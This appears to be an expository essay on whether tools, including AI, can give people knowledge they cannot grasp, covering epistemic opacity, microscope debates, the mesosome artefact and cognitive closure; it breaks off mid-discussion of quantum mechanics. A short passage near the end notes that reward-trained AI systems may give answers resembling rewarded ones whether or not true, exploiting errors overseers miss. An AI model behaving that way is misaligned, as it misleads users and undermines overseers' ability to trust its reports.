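# Tools beyond human comprehension, and whether AI can produce knowledge its users cannot grasp

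## How tools extend what people can do, see and work out

Tools extend people by letting them do and detect things they could not unaided, and computers now also extend what people can work out. In *Theories of Technology as Extension of Human Faculties*, Brey (2000) gives the basic form of this old idea, which is that technical objects extend the human organism by replicating or amplifying its bodily and mental abilities. Artificial intelligence has renewed interest in the idea because some AI systems produce proofs and predictions that people can check or use but cannot follow. Some philosophers and scientists hold that people gain knowledge this way that they could not have reached alone. Others reply that a result nobody grasps is not fully known, or that people lose the understanding they wanted.

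### What the user gets back

A crane lifts a four-tonne beam to the tenth floor of a building. The result is a change in the beam's position, which anyone on the site can see, so nobody has to take it on trust.

An electron microscope sends electrons, not light, at a specimen and builds an image from the way they scatter. Anyone can see a grey shape in the image, but concluding that it is a virus, and not a flaw in the way someone prepared the specimen, is a further step. Microscopists have had to earn trust in such conclusions by checking their images in several independent ways.

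The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) defines a computer simulation, in the narrow sense, as a program that uses step-by-step methods to explore the approximate behavior of a mathematical model. If the model's equations describe continuous change, the programmer divides time and space into small pieces. The computer calculates the system's state at each moment from its state at the moment before, over a very large number of steps, and gives the user the results as numbers.

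*Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) separates three things that a user may take from a climate simulation. The output is the bare number, say 0.44. The outcome is what that number means in the model, that the average sea level rises by 0.44 metres over some period. The result is what scientists conclude about the world, that the real sea would rise by about that much under a certain emissions scenario. Getting from output to outcome requires the computer to have solved the equations correctly, and getting from outcome to result requires the model to resemble the real climate. Scientists cannot yet check the result by looking at the sea, as a crane operator can check a lift by looking at the beam.

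### Extrapolation, conversion and augmentation

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the best-known account of what these tools have in common. Humphreys (2004), in *Extending Ourselves*, drew a parallel between scientific instruments, which widen people's access to the physical world, and computational methods, which widen their ability to model it mathematically. He distinguished three kinds of extension:

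- Extrapolation gives people more of an ability they already have. An optical telescope shows the moons of Jupiter, which a person could see unaided from close enough.
- Conversion turns a quantity into a form that the human senses take. A sonar display turns echoes into a picture.
- Augmentation gives access to something for which people have no natural ability. An MRI scanner responds to the magnetic behaviour of atomic nuclei, and no human sense does.

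The crane is a plain case of extrapolation, but some instruments fit under more than one heading. An augmenting instrument must also convert, or its user would get nothing from it. The electron microscope extrapolates sight by conversion, showing finer detail than the eye can make out.

Simulation is harder to classify. According to Thagard's review of *Extending Ourselves*, Humphreys treats computational devices as the numerical counterparts of instruments, and holds that physical science needs these devices because its calculations are too complex for people alone. That makes simulation look like extrapolation, since people can do arithmetic and the machine does far more of it. It is less clear whether any reasoning tool also augments. *AI as an Epistemic Technology* mentions a suggestion that new notations such as the calculus, and even simple devices such as the average, opened up areas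 of knowledge that people could not reach before, and raises the possibility that neural networks contain something similar. If an AI only extrapolates, people can take the same kinds of steps, but there are too many for them to follow. If it augments, they may lack the concepts to state what it has found.

Some philosophers deny that instruments extend the senses. *Empiricism for cyborgs* (Toon, 2014) describes the dispute between scientific realists, who say that a microscope lets people see microbes, and constructive empiricists, who limit observation to the unaided senses. Bas van Fraassen, the leading constructive empiricist, compares the microscope's image to a rainbow, which many people can see and photograph together even though there is no coloured arch in the sky. He suspends judgement on whether the microbes are real.

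Toon offers the realists an argument that scientists see microbes through a microscope. If a Martian had a mechanism in its head equivalent to a human eye plus a light microscope, most people would readily say that it sees microbes. A scientist using a microscope differs only in that part of the mechanism is outside her head, so she sees them too. The argument draws on the "extended mind" thesis of the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, which holds that an external device can be part of a person's thinking if what it does would count as thinking when done in the head.

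Even if the argument succeeds, it establishes only what the scientist detects. People see without knowing how their eyes work, and the Martian need not know how its mechanism works either. The case is less clear if the Martian has a calculator in its head instead of a microscope. Correct answers to multiplications would occur to it whenever it wanted them, but that leaves open whether it would know them and, separately, whether it would understand any arithmetic.

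### Knowing a product and seeing why it is right

A tool can give someone an answer without showing how to work it out. Suppose Anna and Ben both want the product of 347 and 86. Anna types the numbers into a calculator and reads off 29,842. Ben does long multiplication on paper and sees why the method works.

On the usual philosophical account, a person knows something when it is true, they believe it, their belief is justified, and they are not right merely by luck. Justification is what makes a belief reasonable rather than a guess. Anna's justification comes from the calculator, a type of device that multiplies correctly. Reliabilists think the calculator's reliability is enough, while other philosophers think Anna must also have her own reasons for trusting it. She has some, since calculators have worked well for her before. Few people would deny that she knows the product.

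Ben also sees that 86 is 80 and 6, so the answer must be 347 × 80, which is 27,760, plus 347 × 6, which is 2,082. He sees that writing a row one place further to the left multiplies it by ten. He can therefore explain the method to a child and apply it to new numbers. He can also say that changing 86 to 87 would add one more 347, making the answer 30,189. If a faulty display showed 29,824, he could reject it at a glance, because 7 × 6 ends in a 2 and so must the product. Understanding is this ability to see how the parts of a subject are connected, and people show it by explaining the subject, applying it to new cases and saying what would change if something were different.

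Grasp means understanding a claim and the reasons for it, not just being able to repeat or use the claim. A person can understand a claim without understanding the reasons for it. Anna, who multiplied two numbers on a calculator and got 29,842, understands the claim because she knows what a product is and would notice if someone used her figure as the sum. She doesn't understand why 29,842 is the right answer, beyond the fact that a good calculator displayed it. A small child who copies the digits onto a worksheet understands neither the claim nor the reasons.

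A third pupil has learned through years of drill to do long multiplication without mistakes, but he has no idea why one row moves to the left. He wrote every step himself and can see them all, yet he still does not understand the method. A person can therefore see all the steps of a piece of reasoning without understanding it.

### Epistemic opacity

Anna does not follow what goes on inside her calculator. Humphreys calls this condition epistemic opacity. In 2004 he applied the term to simulations, most of whose steps are "not open to direct inspection and verification". *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2008) gives a general definition. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly those that bear on whether its output deserves belief. It is *essentially*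 epistemically opaque to a person if that person's nature makes it impossible to know all of those elements.

The first condition is easy to meet, since ignorance of a single relevant element is enough. San Pedro points out in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that it depends on what a person happens to know, so a process may stop being opaque to someone as they learn more. Essential opacity depends only on the person's capacities, so study will not remove it, though San Pedro argues that study may reduce it.

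A process can be opaque to many of the people carrying it out without being opaque to all of them. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* shows this with the case of Gaspard de Prony, who divided the making of huge mathematical tables among many human "computers" during the French Revolution. Each worker needed to understand only one small step, though a leading mathematician could, in principle, survey the whole process. Charles Babbage later modelled his calculating engine on this arrangement.

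Humphreys argues that modern simulations run computations so fast and so complex that no person or group can in practice reproduce or understand them. People therefore have to evaluate scientific methods that go beyond their own abilities, a difficulty he calls the anthropocentric predicament. Crooked Timber (2026) observes that human minds are also often opaque to one another, and that people have no access to many of the processes in their own brains. Often people don't know how an output was produced because following the steps would take more effort than the output is worth.

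One of two objections to Humphreys's account that bear on AI concerns speed. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, notes that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer happens too fast for anyone to follow, yet people can examine it afterwards and understand it. So Anna's calculator is opaque to her only in the weaker sense, and a course in electronics would enable her to understand it. Creel instead asks what a person knows about the system: which algorithm it carries out, how the code carries out that algorithm, or how the program ran on one occasion, on particular hardware and data. A person can know one of these without knowing the others.

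Machine learning can produce results that its users cannot trace. Creel describes physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, who were considering neural networks to sort collisions. Their detectors register 600 million collisions a second, and the sorting keeps only about 100 of them. With the neural networks, nobody could reconstruct why the system had kept one collision and discarded another. This worried some of the physicists, because an error in the sorting could be very hard to find.

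Beisbart objects that "epistemically relevant elements" is too vague. If the elements are large chunks of a simulation, such as the state of the model after each simulated year, a scientist can often know them all, and the simulation is not opaque. If they are single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. He considers a revised definition by the philosophers Durán and Formanek, which in his summary counts a process as opaque when people cannot check its correctness by hand. He finds this clearer but too narrow, and proposes that a method is more opaque the harder it is for people to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Beisbart seems right to add understanding, because the drilled pupil can see every step of long multiplication and still not fully understand it. Humphreys's narrower notion is still useful because it separates the problem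 of getting access to the steps from the problem of understanding what they do together.

### Opaque processes and ungraspable results

Opacity in Humphreys's sense is a property of processes. San Pedro states explicitly that an equation or a theorem is not itself opaque, although the process someone uses to reach it may be. Discussions of AI often fail to distinguish the process from its output, so the output needs a separate term. An ungraspable result is an output whose content or supporting reasons its user cannot understand, however anyone reached it.

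A chess engine can produce a simple result through an opaque process. It may examine millions of positions and score them with a neural network whose workings no grandmaster can follow, and then recommend moving a rook one square to the left. A beginner can make that move, and a strong player can test it by playing on from there.

A proof can be too long for anyone to grasp even when every step is open to view. Suppose it runs to millions of lines, each following from earlier lines by a rule that a student could check. A reader can open it at any page and confirm what is there, but no reader can take in the whole and see why the theorem is true, even if the theorem itself fits in one sentence. Humphreys cites a similar case in physics from the physicist Steven Weinberg. A computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and although anyone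 could inspect the tape, it would be very hard to find turbulence or temperature in it.

Whether a user can understand a tool's output depends partly on what the user asks for. A chess engine can give a good move as a plain result, but a user who asks it to show that the move wins may get a tree of variations too large to read. A tool's workings and its output can also both be incomprehensible, as when a neural network that nobody can follow finds an unreadable proof.

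An opaque process and an ungraspable result call for different remedies. If only the process is opaque, people can often check the result directly, as the chess player does. If the result itself is too big for a person to grasp, they have to rely on other people or a second machine to check it.

Someone who relies on a tool in this way may get a true and useful answer. In an interview that Crooked Timber quotes, the mathematician Terence Tao compared AI tools to a helicopter that sets its passengers down at the destination but deprives them of the benefits of the journey. The comparison assumes that the passengers arrive, but it is disputed whether a user can know a result they cannot follow. If they can, there is a further question of what they miss by not understanding it.

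## The argument from cranes and microscopes to AI

Cranes and electron microscopes give people results that they could not get unaided. It is tempting to conclude that AI does the same for reasoning, and that people who use it gain knowledge just as microscopists do. Set out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Tools give people results that their bodies and senses cannot reach.
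2. People rightly credit the users of these tools with the results, though few users could explain how the tool works.
3. AI differs from these tools only in which capacity it extends.
4. So people can gain knowledge through AI that exceeds their direct comprehension.

The first premise is hard to dispute, but the second uses "credit" in two senses. A crane operator who lifts a beam to the tenth floor gets credit for doing something, even if she learns nothing from it, while a biologist who photographs a virus gets credit for finding something out. Because the conclusion is about knowledge, most of its support has to come from the microscope example.

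### What a microscopist needs to know

Light microscopes cannot distinguish two points less than about 200 nanometres apart (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and many viruses are smaller than that. The limit comes from diffraction, the spreading of light as it passes fine detail. In 1873 the German physicist Ernst Abbe explained how diffraction affects a microscope, using closely spaced parallel lines as an example. Some of the light goes straight through the lines, and some bends at an angle θ, where d sin θ = λ, d is the distance between the lines and λ is the wavelength of the light. Closer lines therefore bend the light more. Abbe realised that the lines will not appear in the image unless the lens collects at least the first bent beam as well as the straight one.

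With the best lighting, the smallest spacing that a lens can show is λ/(2NA), where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. Green light has a wavelength of about 550 nanometres and an excellent lens has a numerical aperture of about 1.4, so the limit is about 196 nanometres. Electrons also behave as waves, and an electron accelerated through 100,000 volts has a wavelength near 0.004 nanometres. The magnetic lenses that focus electrons are too imperfect to take full advantage of this short wavelength, but they still show far finer detail than glass lenses can.

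Few biologists who use an electron microscope could go through that derivation. The philosopher Ian Hacking thought this did not matter. He first asked "Do we see through a microscope?" in 1981, according to Franklin's *Experimental Questions* (1993). In *Microscopes*, a 1983 book chapter, Hacking argued that people need theory to build a microscope but not to use one. Microscopists before Abbe had the wrong theory of their instrument, but much of what they believed from using it was still right. Hacking also describes the field emission microscope, which produced pictures of ring-shaped molecules. Scientists at first thought the pictures were something like shadows. They later learned that diffraction produced them, but trusted them as much as before.

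Hacking's main example of how something other than theory can justify a microscopist's belief is a set of small dots that a low-powered electron microscope shows in blood platelets. The dots might have been artefacts, created by the instrument or by the preparation of the specimen. Researchers mounted slices of platelet on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square, then photographed the same squares with the electron microscope and with a fluorescence microscope, which records light that the specimen re-emits. The dots appeared in the same arrangement in both sets of pictures. Electron transmission and fluorescence have almost nothing in common physically, and Hacking says it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if both produced the same false pattern time after time. The researchers could therefore conclude that the dots were in the platelets without knowing what they were. Hacking's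 mentor Richard Skaer had expected to prove that the dots were artefacts, but gave up the idea within five minutes of looking at the pictures.

Hacking's next source of confidence is intervention. A biologist can push a fine glass needle into one part of a cell, inject fluid, and watch it come out where the image showed that part to be. He thinks people learn to see with a microscope mainly by intervening in this way. Intervention supports the light microscope better than the electron microscope, because specimens in a conventional electron microscope are dead. Confidence in electron images depends more on agreement with other instruments.

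Hacking's last argument concerns the lettered grids. A manufacturer draws a large grid in pen and ink, shrinks it photographically and deposits metal on the result, producing a disc that is barely visible. Under a microscope, the disc shows the letters drawn on the large grid, and a dozen kinds of microscope that work on unrelated principles all show them. Hacking says that anyone who doubted the grid's structure would have to suppose that a demon was set on deceiving microscopists.

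These reasons for trust developed slowly. In 1800 the anatomist Xavier Bichat would not allow a microscope in his laboratory, and Hacking considers this sensible, since the lenses of the day mainly showed their own defects. In the 1860s microscopists were still arguing about whether the globules they saw, which turned out to be artefacts, belonged to living tissue. The second premise therefore needs a qualification, since users deserve credit for what an instrument shows only once they can tell its artefacts from real structure.

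### Van Fraassen's doubt

Bas van Fraassen's agnosticism about microbes goes with his view of instruments. In *Constructive Empiricism Now* (2001), he proposes thinking of them as engines that create new visible phenomena, rather than as windows onto an invisible world. Scientific theories must then account for those phenomena, as they must for rainbows.

A microscope image seems to differ from a rainbow because it looks like an image *of* something. Van Fraassen agrees that people can treat it that way, but contrasts it with the reflection of a tree in water. Someone on the bank can look at both the tree and its reflection, and can check how the two line up as she walks along. Nobody can make the same comparison for a paramecium, a single-celled pond creature, because nobody can look at one without an instrument. In his view, people therefore only assume that the image corresponds to the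 creature.

Hacking claims to know the grid's pattern because "we made the grid" that way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, van Fraassen objects that this assumes the manufacturer succeeded, which is the point in dispute. He adds that agreement between microscopes proves their accuracy only if persistent similarities must have a true explanation, and he rejects that principle.

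The first of these objections has some force, because Hacking says that people know the manufacturing process is reliable partly from checking the results with microscopes. But people can also check the process on grids large enough to see, and it would be strange if it began to fail at exactly the size where the grids become too small for the human eye. Accepting the second objection means leaving the agreement of a dozen unrelated instruments unexplained, which is consistent but which few working scientists would find attractive.

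Other critics dispute the comparison between microscope images and reflections. Feser (2026), in *Van Fraassen on microscopy*, thinks a microscope is more like a pair of glasses than a pond, because a person wearing glasses sees the books on a shelf, not an image of them in the lenses. Marc Alspector-Kelly, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that unaided sight is no different from the microscope, since a person looking straight at a tree also has to assume that her visual experience corresponds to it. Van Fraassen's defenders can reply that visual experiences are not public objects, because nobody can photograph them.

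This dispute weakens the argument about AI less than it might seem to. Van Fraassen defends the right to withhold belief, but says he respects the rationality of people who do believe. His doubt applies only to things that nobody can observe unaided. Anyone can check an AI's forecast of rain by going outside the next day, so his view allows people to learn about the weather from such forecasts.

One of his replies does suggest a more cautious way to describe what an AI provides. The philosopher Paul Churchland imagined humanoids born with electron microscopes attached to their left eyes, who would say that they see viruses. Van Fraassen answered that people who did not accept the humanoids as members of their community of observers would treat them as "reliable indicators" of whatever a human with an electron microscope reliably indicates. People can rely on an indicator without accepting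 its description of what it detects. A chess player does this when she plays a computer's recommended move but ignores its evaluation of the position.

### The mesosome

For about fifteen years electron microscopists believed in a part of the bacterial cell that turned out to be an artefact. In the 1950s they began to see folded bags of membrane, later named mesosomes, inside certain bacteria. Biologists suggested that mesosomes helped the cell divide, build its wall or copy its DNA. According to *The Bacterial Nucleoid*, a personal recollection of an Amsterdam laboratory, its director Woutera van Iterson often saw mesosomes touching the part of the cell that holds the DNA, which seemed to support a role in separating the copied DNA.

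A conventional electron microscope needs a dry specimen in a vacuum. Microscopists therefore fixed the bacteria with a chemical such as osmium tetroxide, which hardens the cell's structures. They then removed the water, stained the cells and cut them into thin slices. Around 1967 Nanne Nanninga, who worked in the same laboratory, began to use another method, freeze-fracture. He froze the bacteria, broke them open and examined a replica of the broken surface.

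Nanninga, in *Molecular Cytology of 'Little Animals'*, recalls that he found no mesosomes in bacteria that he had frozen without fixing them. They appeared when he fixed the cells with osmium tetroxide before freezing. Since he had frozen and fractured both sets of cells, the difference suggested that the fixative had produced the mesosomes. His conference talks met with disbelief and sometimes open hostility, and he ended a 1971 paper with a warning about chemically fixed material that was milder than his actual view. By the late 1970s most microbiologists had accepted that mesosomes were artefacts.

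Later methods used no fixative or stain. Dubochet, McDowall and colleagues (1983), in *Electron microscopy of frozen-hydrated bacteria*, for example, cut sections from frozen bacteria that still contained their water. Cutting damaged the sections badly, but the damage always followed the direction of the knife, so a microscopist could recognise it and allow for it. Mesosomes had been harder to recognise as artefacts because they looked like something a cell might contain.

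The historian Nicolas Rasmussen used this episode against the kind of argument that Hacking made. As *Defending Robustness* (1994) summarises his case, agreement between techniques failed as a test of what is real, because microscopists prepared bacteria in various ways and kept finding mesosomes. It did fail for a time, and Nanninga's result shows why. Thin slicing and freeze-fracture are very different techniques, yet both show mesosomes if the cells are fixed first. Agreement between techniques is no evidence against an error they share, though it is good evidence against an error that only one of them would make.

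In 2026, however, *Ultrastructure Analysis by Cryo-Electron Tomography Revealed Mesosomes in the Gram-negative Delftia acidovorans* reported elaborate inward folds of membrane in a different kind of bacterium, in images of rapidly frozen cells. Some bacteria may therefore contain structures that resemble mesosomes. The earlier pictures are still not reliable evidence of them, because fixation could produce the same appearance whether or not the living cell had such folds.

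The biologists of the 1960s met the standard in the second premise as it is usually stated, since they used a powerful instrument competently without being able to explain everything about it. Yet they did not know that bacteria contain mesosomes, because the mesosomes in their pictures were artifacts of the procedure. The field corrected the error because someone could vary one step of the procedure and see whether the result changed. A user can leave this work to others, as long as someone is able to do it.

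### Whether AI is an ordinary extension

The premise that AI differs from cranes and microscopes only in which capacity it extends has serious support. Thagard finds that Humphreys's parallel between computation and instruments holds not only in physics but also in psychology and neuroscience, because the mechanisms those two fields describe are also too complicated for anyone to work out their consequences by hand.

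The old idea that tools extend their users also supports the argument. In *Tools, senses, and machine learning*, Weinberger (2019) recalls that the media theorist Marshall McLuhan's favourite example was a blind person's cane, which extends the sense of touch. The philosopher Martin Heidegger had observed that people stop noticing a tool when it works well.

Machine learning fits this idea less easily, partly because of the kinds of mistakes it makes. Weinberger says that developers sometimes laugh when they discover why a system made a mistake, which is often the "insane literalism" with which it handles its data. The user of a cane soon learns how it can mislead, but a machine learning system may make mistakes that no person would make and that its user therefore does not think to look for. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, notes that some researchers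 already describe AI systems as "alien" collaborators.

Other tools make strange errors too. One type of light microscope puts lopsided fringes around objects, and Hacking says its users learn from practice to disregard them, whether or not they know the cause. They can learn this because the fringes appear the same way every time. Similarly, users can learn AI's mistakes if the mistakes are regular enough, however alien the process behind them.

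### Results that people can read

Anyone on a building site can see where a crane has put a beam, and engineers design microscopes to produce images for human eyes. An AI's output is not restricted in this way. It might produce a proof too long for anyone to read, or a classification that matches no concept its users have.

Defenders of the analogy can reply that many instruments also produce results that an untrained person cannot read. Crystallographers often study their specimens in a kind of image where distances are roughly inverted, so that what is close together appears far apart and vice versa, and with training they find it natural. The Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio telescopes, produces its images of black holes by using algorithms to reconstruct them from incomplete data. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, explain that each pair of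 telescopes supplies only a small sample of information about the source, and that many very different images would fit the data. To get a single picture, programmers have to build in further assumptions, such as how smooth the image should be. Some astronomers regard these algorithms as part of the telescope.

The reply shows that people can learn to read unfamiliar outputs, and that software can make unreadable data readable. In each case, however, the process ends with something a person understands. Suppose a microscope produced only a list of ten million numbers, and nobody could turn the list into an image. Its owner would have a record of the specimen but would not know its shape. A user who cannot take in an AI's result is in the same position, and the success of microscopes does not show that she knows what the result means.

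People can understand many AI results, such as a recommended chess move or a forecast of rain, even when the process that produced them is obscure. The analogy with cranes and microscopes applies only to results of this kind.

### An instrument, an expert or neither

Physicists can explain why an electron microscope works, but nobody can give a comparable explanation for most large neural networks. Defenders of AI can reply that useful instruments have often preceded the theory that explains them. Duede's examples include seventeenth-century astronomers, who did not know how their lenses magnified and had no adequate account of refraction. Galileo kept improving his telescopes anyway. Alchemists used litmus to test for acids centuries before anyone knew about pH.

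But Duede denies that this precedent covers deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. He distinguishes two kinds of scientific instrument by what makes them reliable.

A Geiger counter is a *physically mediated* instrument. It contains a gas with a strong electric field across it. When a particle of radiation knocks an electron loose from the gas, that electron frees others, and the resulting avalanche produces a detectable pulse of charge. Under the right conditions, the particle causes the pulse by physical necessity, whether or not anyone knows why. Early telescopes are also in this group, which is why astronomers could rely on them without a theory of optics. The chapter *Experience generalized* makes the related argument that the authority of experience always came from an unbroken physical connection with the thing observed, not from the involvement of human sense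 organs.

A computer simulation is a *theoretically mediated* instrument. It carries out a procedure that people designed, and its reliability depends on whether that procedure is sound. Nobody could repeat all of its arithmetic in practice, but Duede does not think this matters much, because scientists can examine the equations and the method of solving them. In principle, they could do the whole calculation with pen and paper.

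Duede argues that a trained neural network belongs in neither group. It is a very large mathematical function that turns input numbers into output numbers, so no physical law guarantees that its answers are right. Scientists can inspect every number in the function, but nobody designed the rules it follows. Scientists do not know what those rules are, or even whether the network contains any that a person could understand. They therefore cannot say when the rules hold and when they fail, whereas they can for a method of solving equations.

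Another possibility is that a network is like an expert. Duede imagines a physicist who accepts a theorem without being able to follow its proof, relying on the reputation of the respected mathematician who proved it and on the reviewers who checked it. Duede considers this acceptable only because the proof exists and someone competent has evaluated it. If a network has reasons for its outputs, nobody can evaluate them in that way. Researchers can estimate how a slight change in the input would change the output, and then guess what the network was responding to, whereas they can assess a colleague's argument directly.

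Duede assumes that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, and thinks that philosophers need a new account of what justifies them. His claim that methods of interpreting networks reveal only local behaviour is about the methods he was considering in 2022, and better ones would weaken it.

His contrast with physical instruments is also less sharp than it looks. When a network labels a medical scan, a physical chain runs from the patient's body through the scanner to the label. Duede himself says that people long trusted mercury thermometers because they had observed that the mercury's expansion matched changes in temperature. A network's users also rely on observed correlations. Thermometers and networks differ in the cases that people haven't tested. Mercury expands the same way in a room where nobody has tried it, while a network fitted to one collection of scans may give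 poor answers on scans from somewhere else.

### Calibration and independent checks

Scientists test an instrument on cases where they already know the answer. Hacking's lettered grid can serve this purpose, since blurred or distorted letters would show that the microscope was faulty. Similarly, AI developers hold back part of their data during training and then test the system on it. A system that scores well seems to have passed the same sort of test as the microscope.

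Duede gives two reasons for thinking such a score is not enough. One is that training can produce many networks with equally good scores, and these may behave differently in use. Suppose two networks each classify 98 of 100 held-back scans correctly, but one responds to the tumour and the other to a mark that the hospital's scanner leaves on images of seriously ill patients. A test set from that hospital cannot distinguish them, and the second network will fail elsewhere. The other reason is that in some fields unusual events are so varied, and together so common, that even a large test set will miss many of them.

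Checks by other methods can help with both problems. Doboszewski and Elder consider whether astronomers should use machine learning to produce images of black holes. Machine learning could speed up the work, since the Event Horizon Telescope collects data faster than scientists can analyse them. For example, the image of one black hole published in 2025 used observations from 2021. Doboszewski and Elder conclude that astronomers should trust opaque methods only where other methods provide independent checks. Where such checks exist, they see little need to make the network intelligible, and they cite Hacking on microscopes as a precedent for trusting a tool without understanding it.

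Their main worry about some of the proposed methods is the simulations they depend on, rather than the network itself. These simulations model hot plasma in a black hole's gravity, and scientists do not fully understand why they succeed or fail for one source, the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way. Two networks that learned from the same flawed simulations could agree on a false feature, just as two techniques agreed on mesosomes in cells that had received the same fixative. A useful check has to come from a method that does not share the likely source of error.

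If people had to confirm every AI result by another route, AI would save them time but would not extend what they can know. Microscopists did not have to confirm every electron image this way. Skaer could compare his two sets of pictures because a weak electron microscope shows about as much detail as a powerful light microscope. Scientists can test electron images where the two instruments overlap, then study detail that no light microscope can show. AI users can also test a system on problems people can solve by other means, then give it harder ones. But microscopists have physical reasons to expect electrons to behave the same way at the finer scale. AI users often have no comparable reason to expect a system that does well on easier problems to do well on harder ones, so their confidence should fall faster as they move away from the cases they have checked.

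### Tools with aims

Using many AI systems is more like asking someone a question than like reading an instrument. A microscope can mislead its user, but it has no goals. Developers train many AI systems by rewarding some outputs over others, and a system may then produce answers that resemble the rewarded ones whether or not they are true. Some systems also pursue goals over many steps.

But people learn from others who have their own aims, so this difference alone cannot show that AI gives its users no knowledge. Allchin (1999), in *Do We See Through a Social Microscope?*, compares a scientist's credibility with a microscope's image, treating both as indirect ways of selecting what is reliable. Duede adds that the justification for a scientist's claim depends on evidence and reasoning, which others can assess separately from her motives. Likewise, a chess player can test an engine's move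 without asking what the engine's developers rewarded.

An AI's aims matter more when the user cannot test its answers. Training can favour errors that the user will miss if the people giving the rewards miss them too, whereas a fault in a lens has no such tendency. In that case, the AI's good record on questions that people can check is weaker evidence about its answers to questions they cannot check.

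### The version that survives

The original argument therefore fails because it wrongly assumes that AI differs from cranes and microscopes only in the capacity it extends. A narrower argument avoids this problem. People can learn from a tool whose workings they cannot follow if they understand what its result means and someone has an independent way to catch its errors in similar cases. Microscopes now meet both conditions for a wide range of specimens, and some AI systems meet them for some tasks. Whether a particular AI system meets them depends on that system, just as it depended on the microscope in 1800.

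The narrower argument supports only one reading of the conclusion that people can gain knowledge which "exceeds their direct comprehension". On that reading, people can know a claim they understand, such as the position of a tumour, without understanding the process that led to it. The argument does not support the idea that they could know a claim whose content they cannot understand, because no microscope has ever given its users knowledge of that kind.

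## Whether any truth is permanently beyond human grasp

If people can learn from a machine only what they understand, the limits of their understanding also limit what machines can teach them. A person may fail to grasp something for three different reasons:

- It may be too long, like a proof of several million easy lines.
- The person may lack the concepts. Archimedes could not have followed a lecture on electrons, but a good teacher could have taught him the physics.
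- The person's kind of mind may be unable to form the concepts. No teacher could get a rat to understand prime numbers.

When a proof is too long to follow, more time or a shorter proof can solve the problem, and teaching can supply missing concepts. Only an inability to form the concepts is permanent. Philosophers call this inability cognitive closure, and they disagree about whether people are subject to it. Someone baffled by a machine's output usually can't tell whether the obstacle is length, missing concepts or cognitive closure.

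### The case for cognitive closure

The usual definition of cognitive closure comes from the philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of that property or an understanding of that theory. Closure therefore depends on the kind of mind. People can do elementary arithmetic, for example, but armadillos cannot. A property can also be real even if some minds are closed to it, as electrons are real although monkeys presumably cannot think about them.

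McGinn thinks that people cannot grasp whatever property of the brain makes it conscious. He is sure that this property exists and is not miraculous, but he argues that neither of the two ways of looking for it can succeed. Introspection acquaints people with their conscious states but not with how those states depend on the brain. People can also observe the brain, but they perceive it as parts laid out in space, and McGinn thinks no arrangement of such parts would make it clear why a brain is conscious.

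Scientists often infer things they cannot observe, and McGinn considers whether they could find the property that explains consciousness this way. He thinks they form new concepts largely by extending old ones. They arrived at the concept of a molecule, for example, by imagining something like an ordinary object but much smaller. They need only further physical properties to explain what they observe in the brain, so he doubts that this method would ever lead them to the property that explains consciousness. He says that even more intelligent descendants, with much larger frontal lobes, would have the same problem if they still formed their concepts of the world from perception and introspection.

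The philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983) argued more generally that the mind's structure limits the kinds of problems people can solve, and so what they can know. He called this epistemic boundedness. His reasoning does not depend on anything special about consciousness. Any finite mind has some built-in structure that determines what it can represent, so there are likely to be thoughts it cannot have.

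The linguist Noam Chomsky considers it a truism that some truths are permanently beyond human grasp, a view critics call "mysterianism". In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, Chomsky (2014) argues from biology that whatever gives an organism its abilities also limits them. The genes that enable people to grow arms and legs prevent them from growing wings. He expects the same of the mind, and notes that rats cannot learn to run a maze based on prime numbers however long they train. He adds that people should be grateful for their limits, because a mind with no built-in structure would have no abilities either.

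Chomsky's argument makes it likely that the human mind has limits, but does not show where they are. The comparison with rats is also weaker than it looks, since a rat cannot write anything down, ask another rat for help or invent a notation. McGinn mentions, as a warning, that the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke thought a true science of matter was forever beyond human reach, and physics seems to have proved him wrong.

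McGinn's best examples are concepts of experience. A man blind from birth cannot grasp what it is like to see red, and no human can grasp what echolocation is like for a bat. McGinn uses these cases against the idea that a creature capable of reasoning can eventually acquire any concept. Cleverness and study do seem unable to supply these concepts. But a mathematician does not need to know what echolocation is like to follow a proof. McGinn also concedes that mathematical concepts do not seem to be tied to perception or introspection, the two sources his argument depends on. His argument therefore gives little reason to expect closure in mathematics.

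### Correct theories that nobody can picture

Two philosophers and a physicist, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), reply in detail to all three writers in *The end of science?*. They object that talk of closure conflates several kinds of limit. People have *representational access* to part of the world if they can develop an accurate scientific account of it, and *imaginative understanding* if they comprehend that account immediately and intuitively. McGinn sometimes says that the correct theory of mind and brain is inaccessible, but some of his evidence is that people feel confused when they think about the subject. Confusion is a sign that they lack imaginative understanding, though they might still be able to find the correct theory.

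One of their illustrations is the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Nobody can picture one as people picture a cube, but its corners and edges are easy to count. Sliding a square out of its own plane produces a cube, and sliding a cube in a fourth direction produces a tesseract. The tesseract has the cube's 8 corners at the start of the slide and 8 more at the end, making 16. It has the cube's 12 edges at the start, 12 more at the end, and 8 that the corners trace along the way, making 32. The same reasoning gives 24 square faces.

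Quantum mechanics is a more serious case. Its predictions are extremely accurate, but physicists struggle to say what the quantum world is like. In ordinary probability, adding a second way for something to happen cannot make it less likely. Quantum mechanics instead assigns each way a number called an amplitude, which may be negative or complex. The amplitudes are added, and the probability is the square of the total's size. Suppose a particle can reach a detector by two routes, with amplitudes of 0.5 and −0.5. With only one route open, the probability of detection is 0.25. With both open, the amplitudes add to zero, so the particle never arrives. A student can learn this calculation in an afternoon and still find it baffling.

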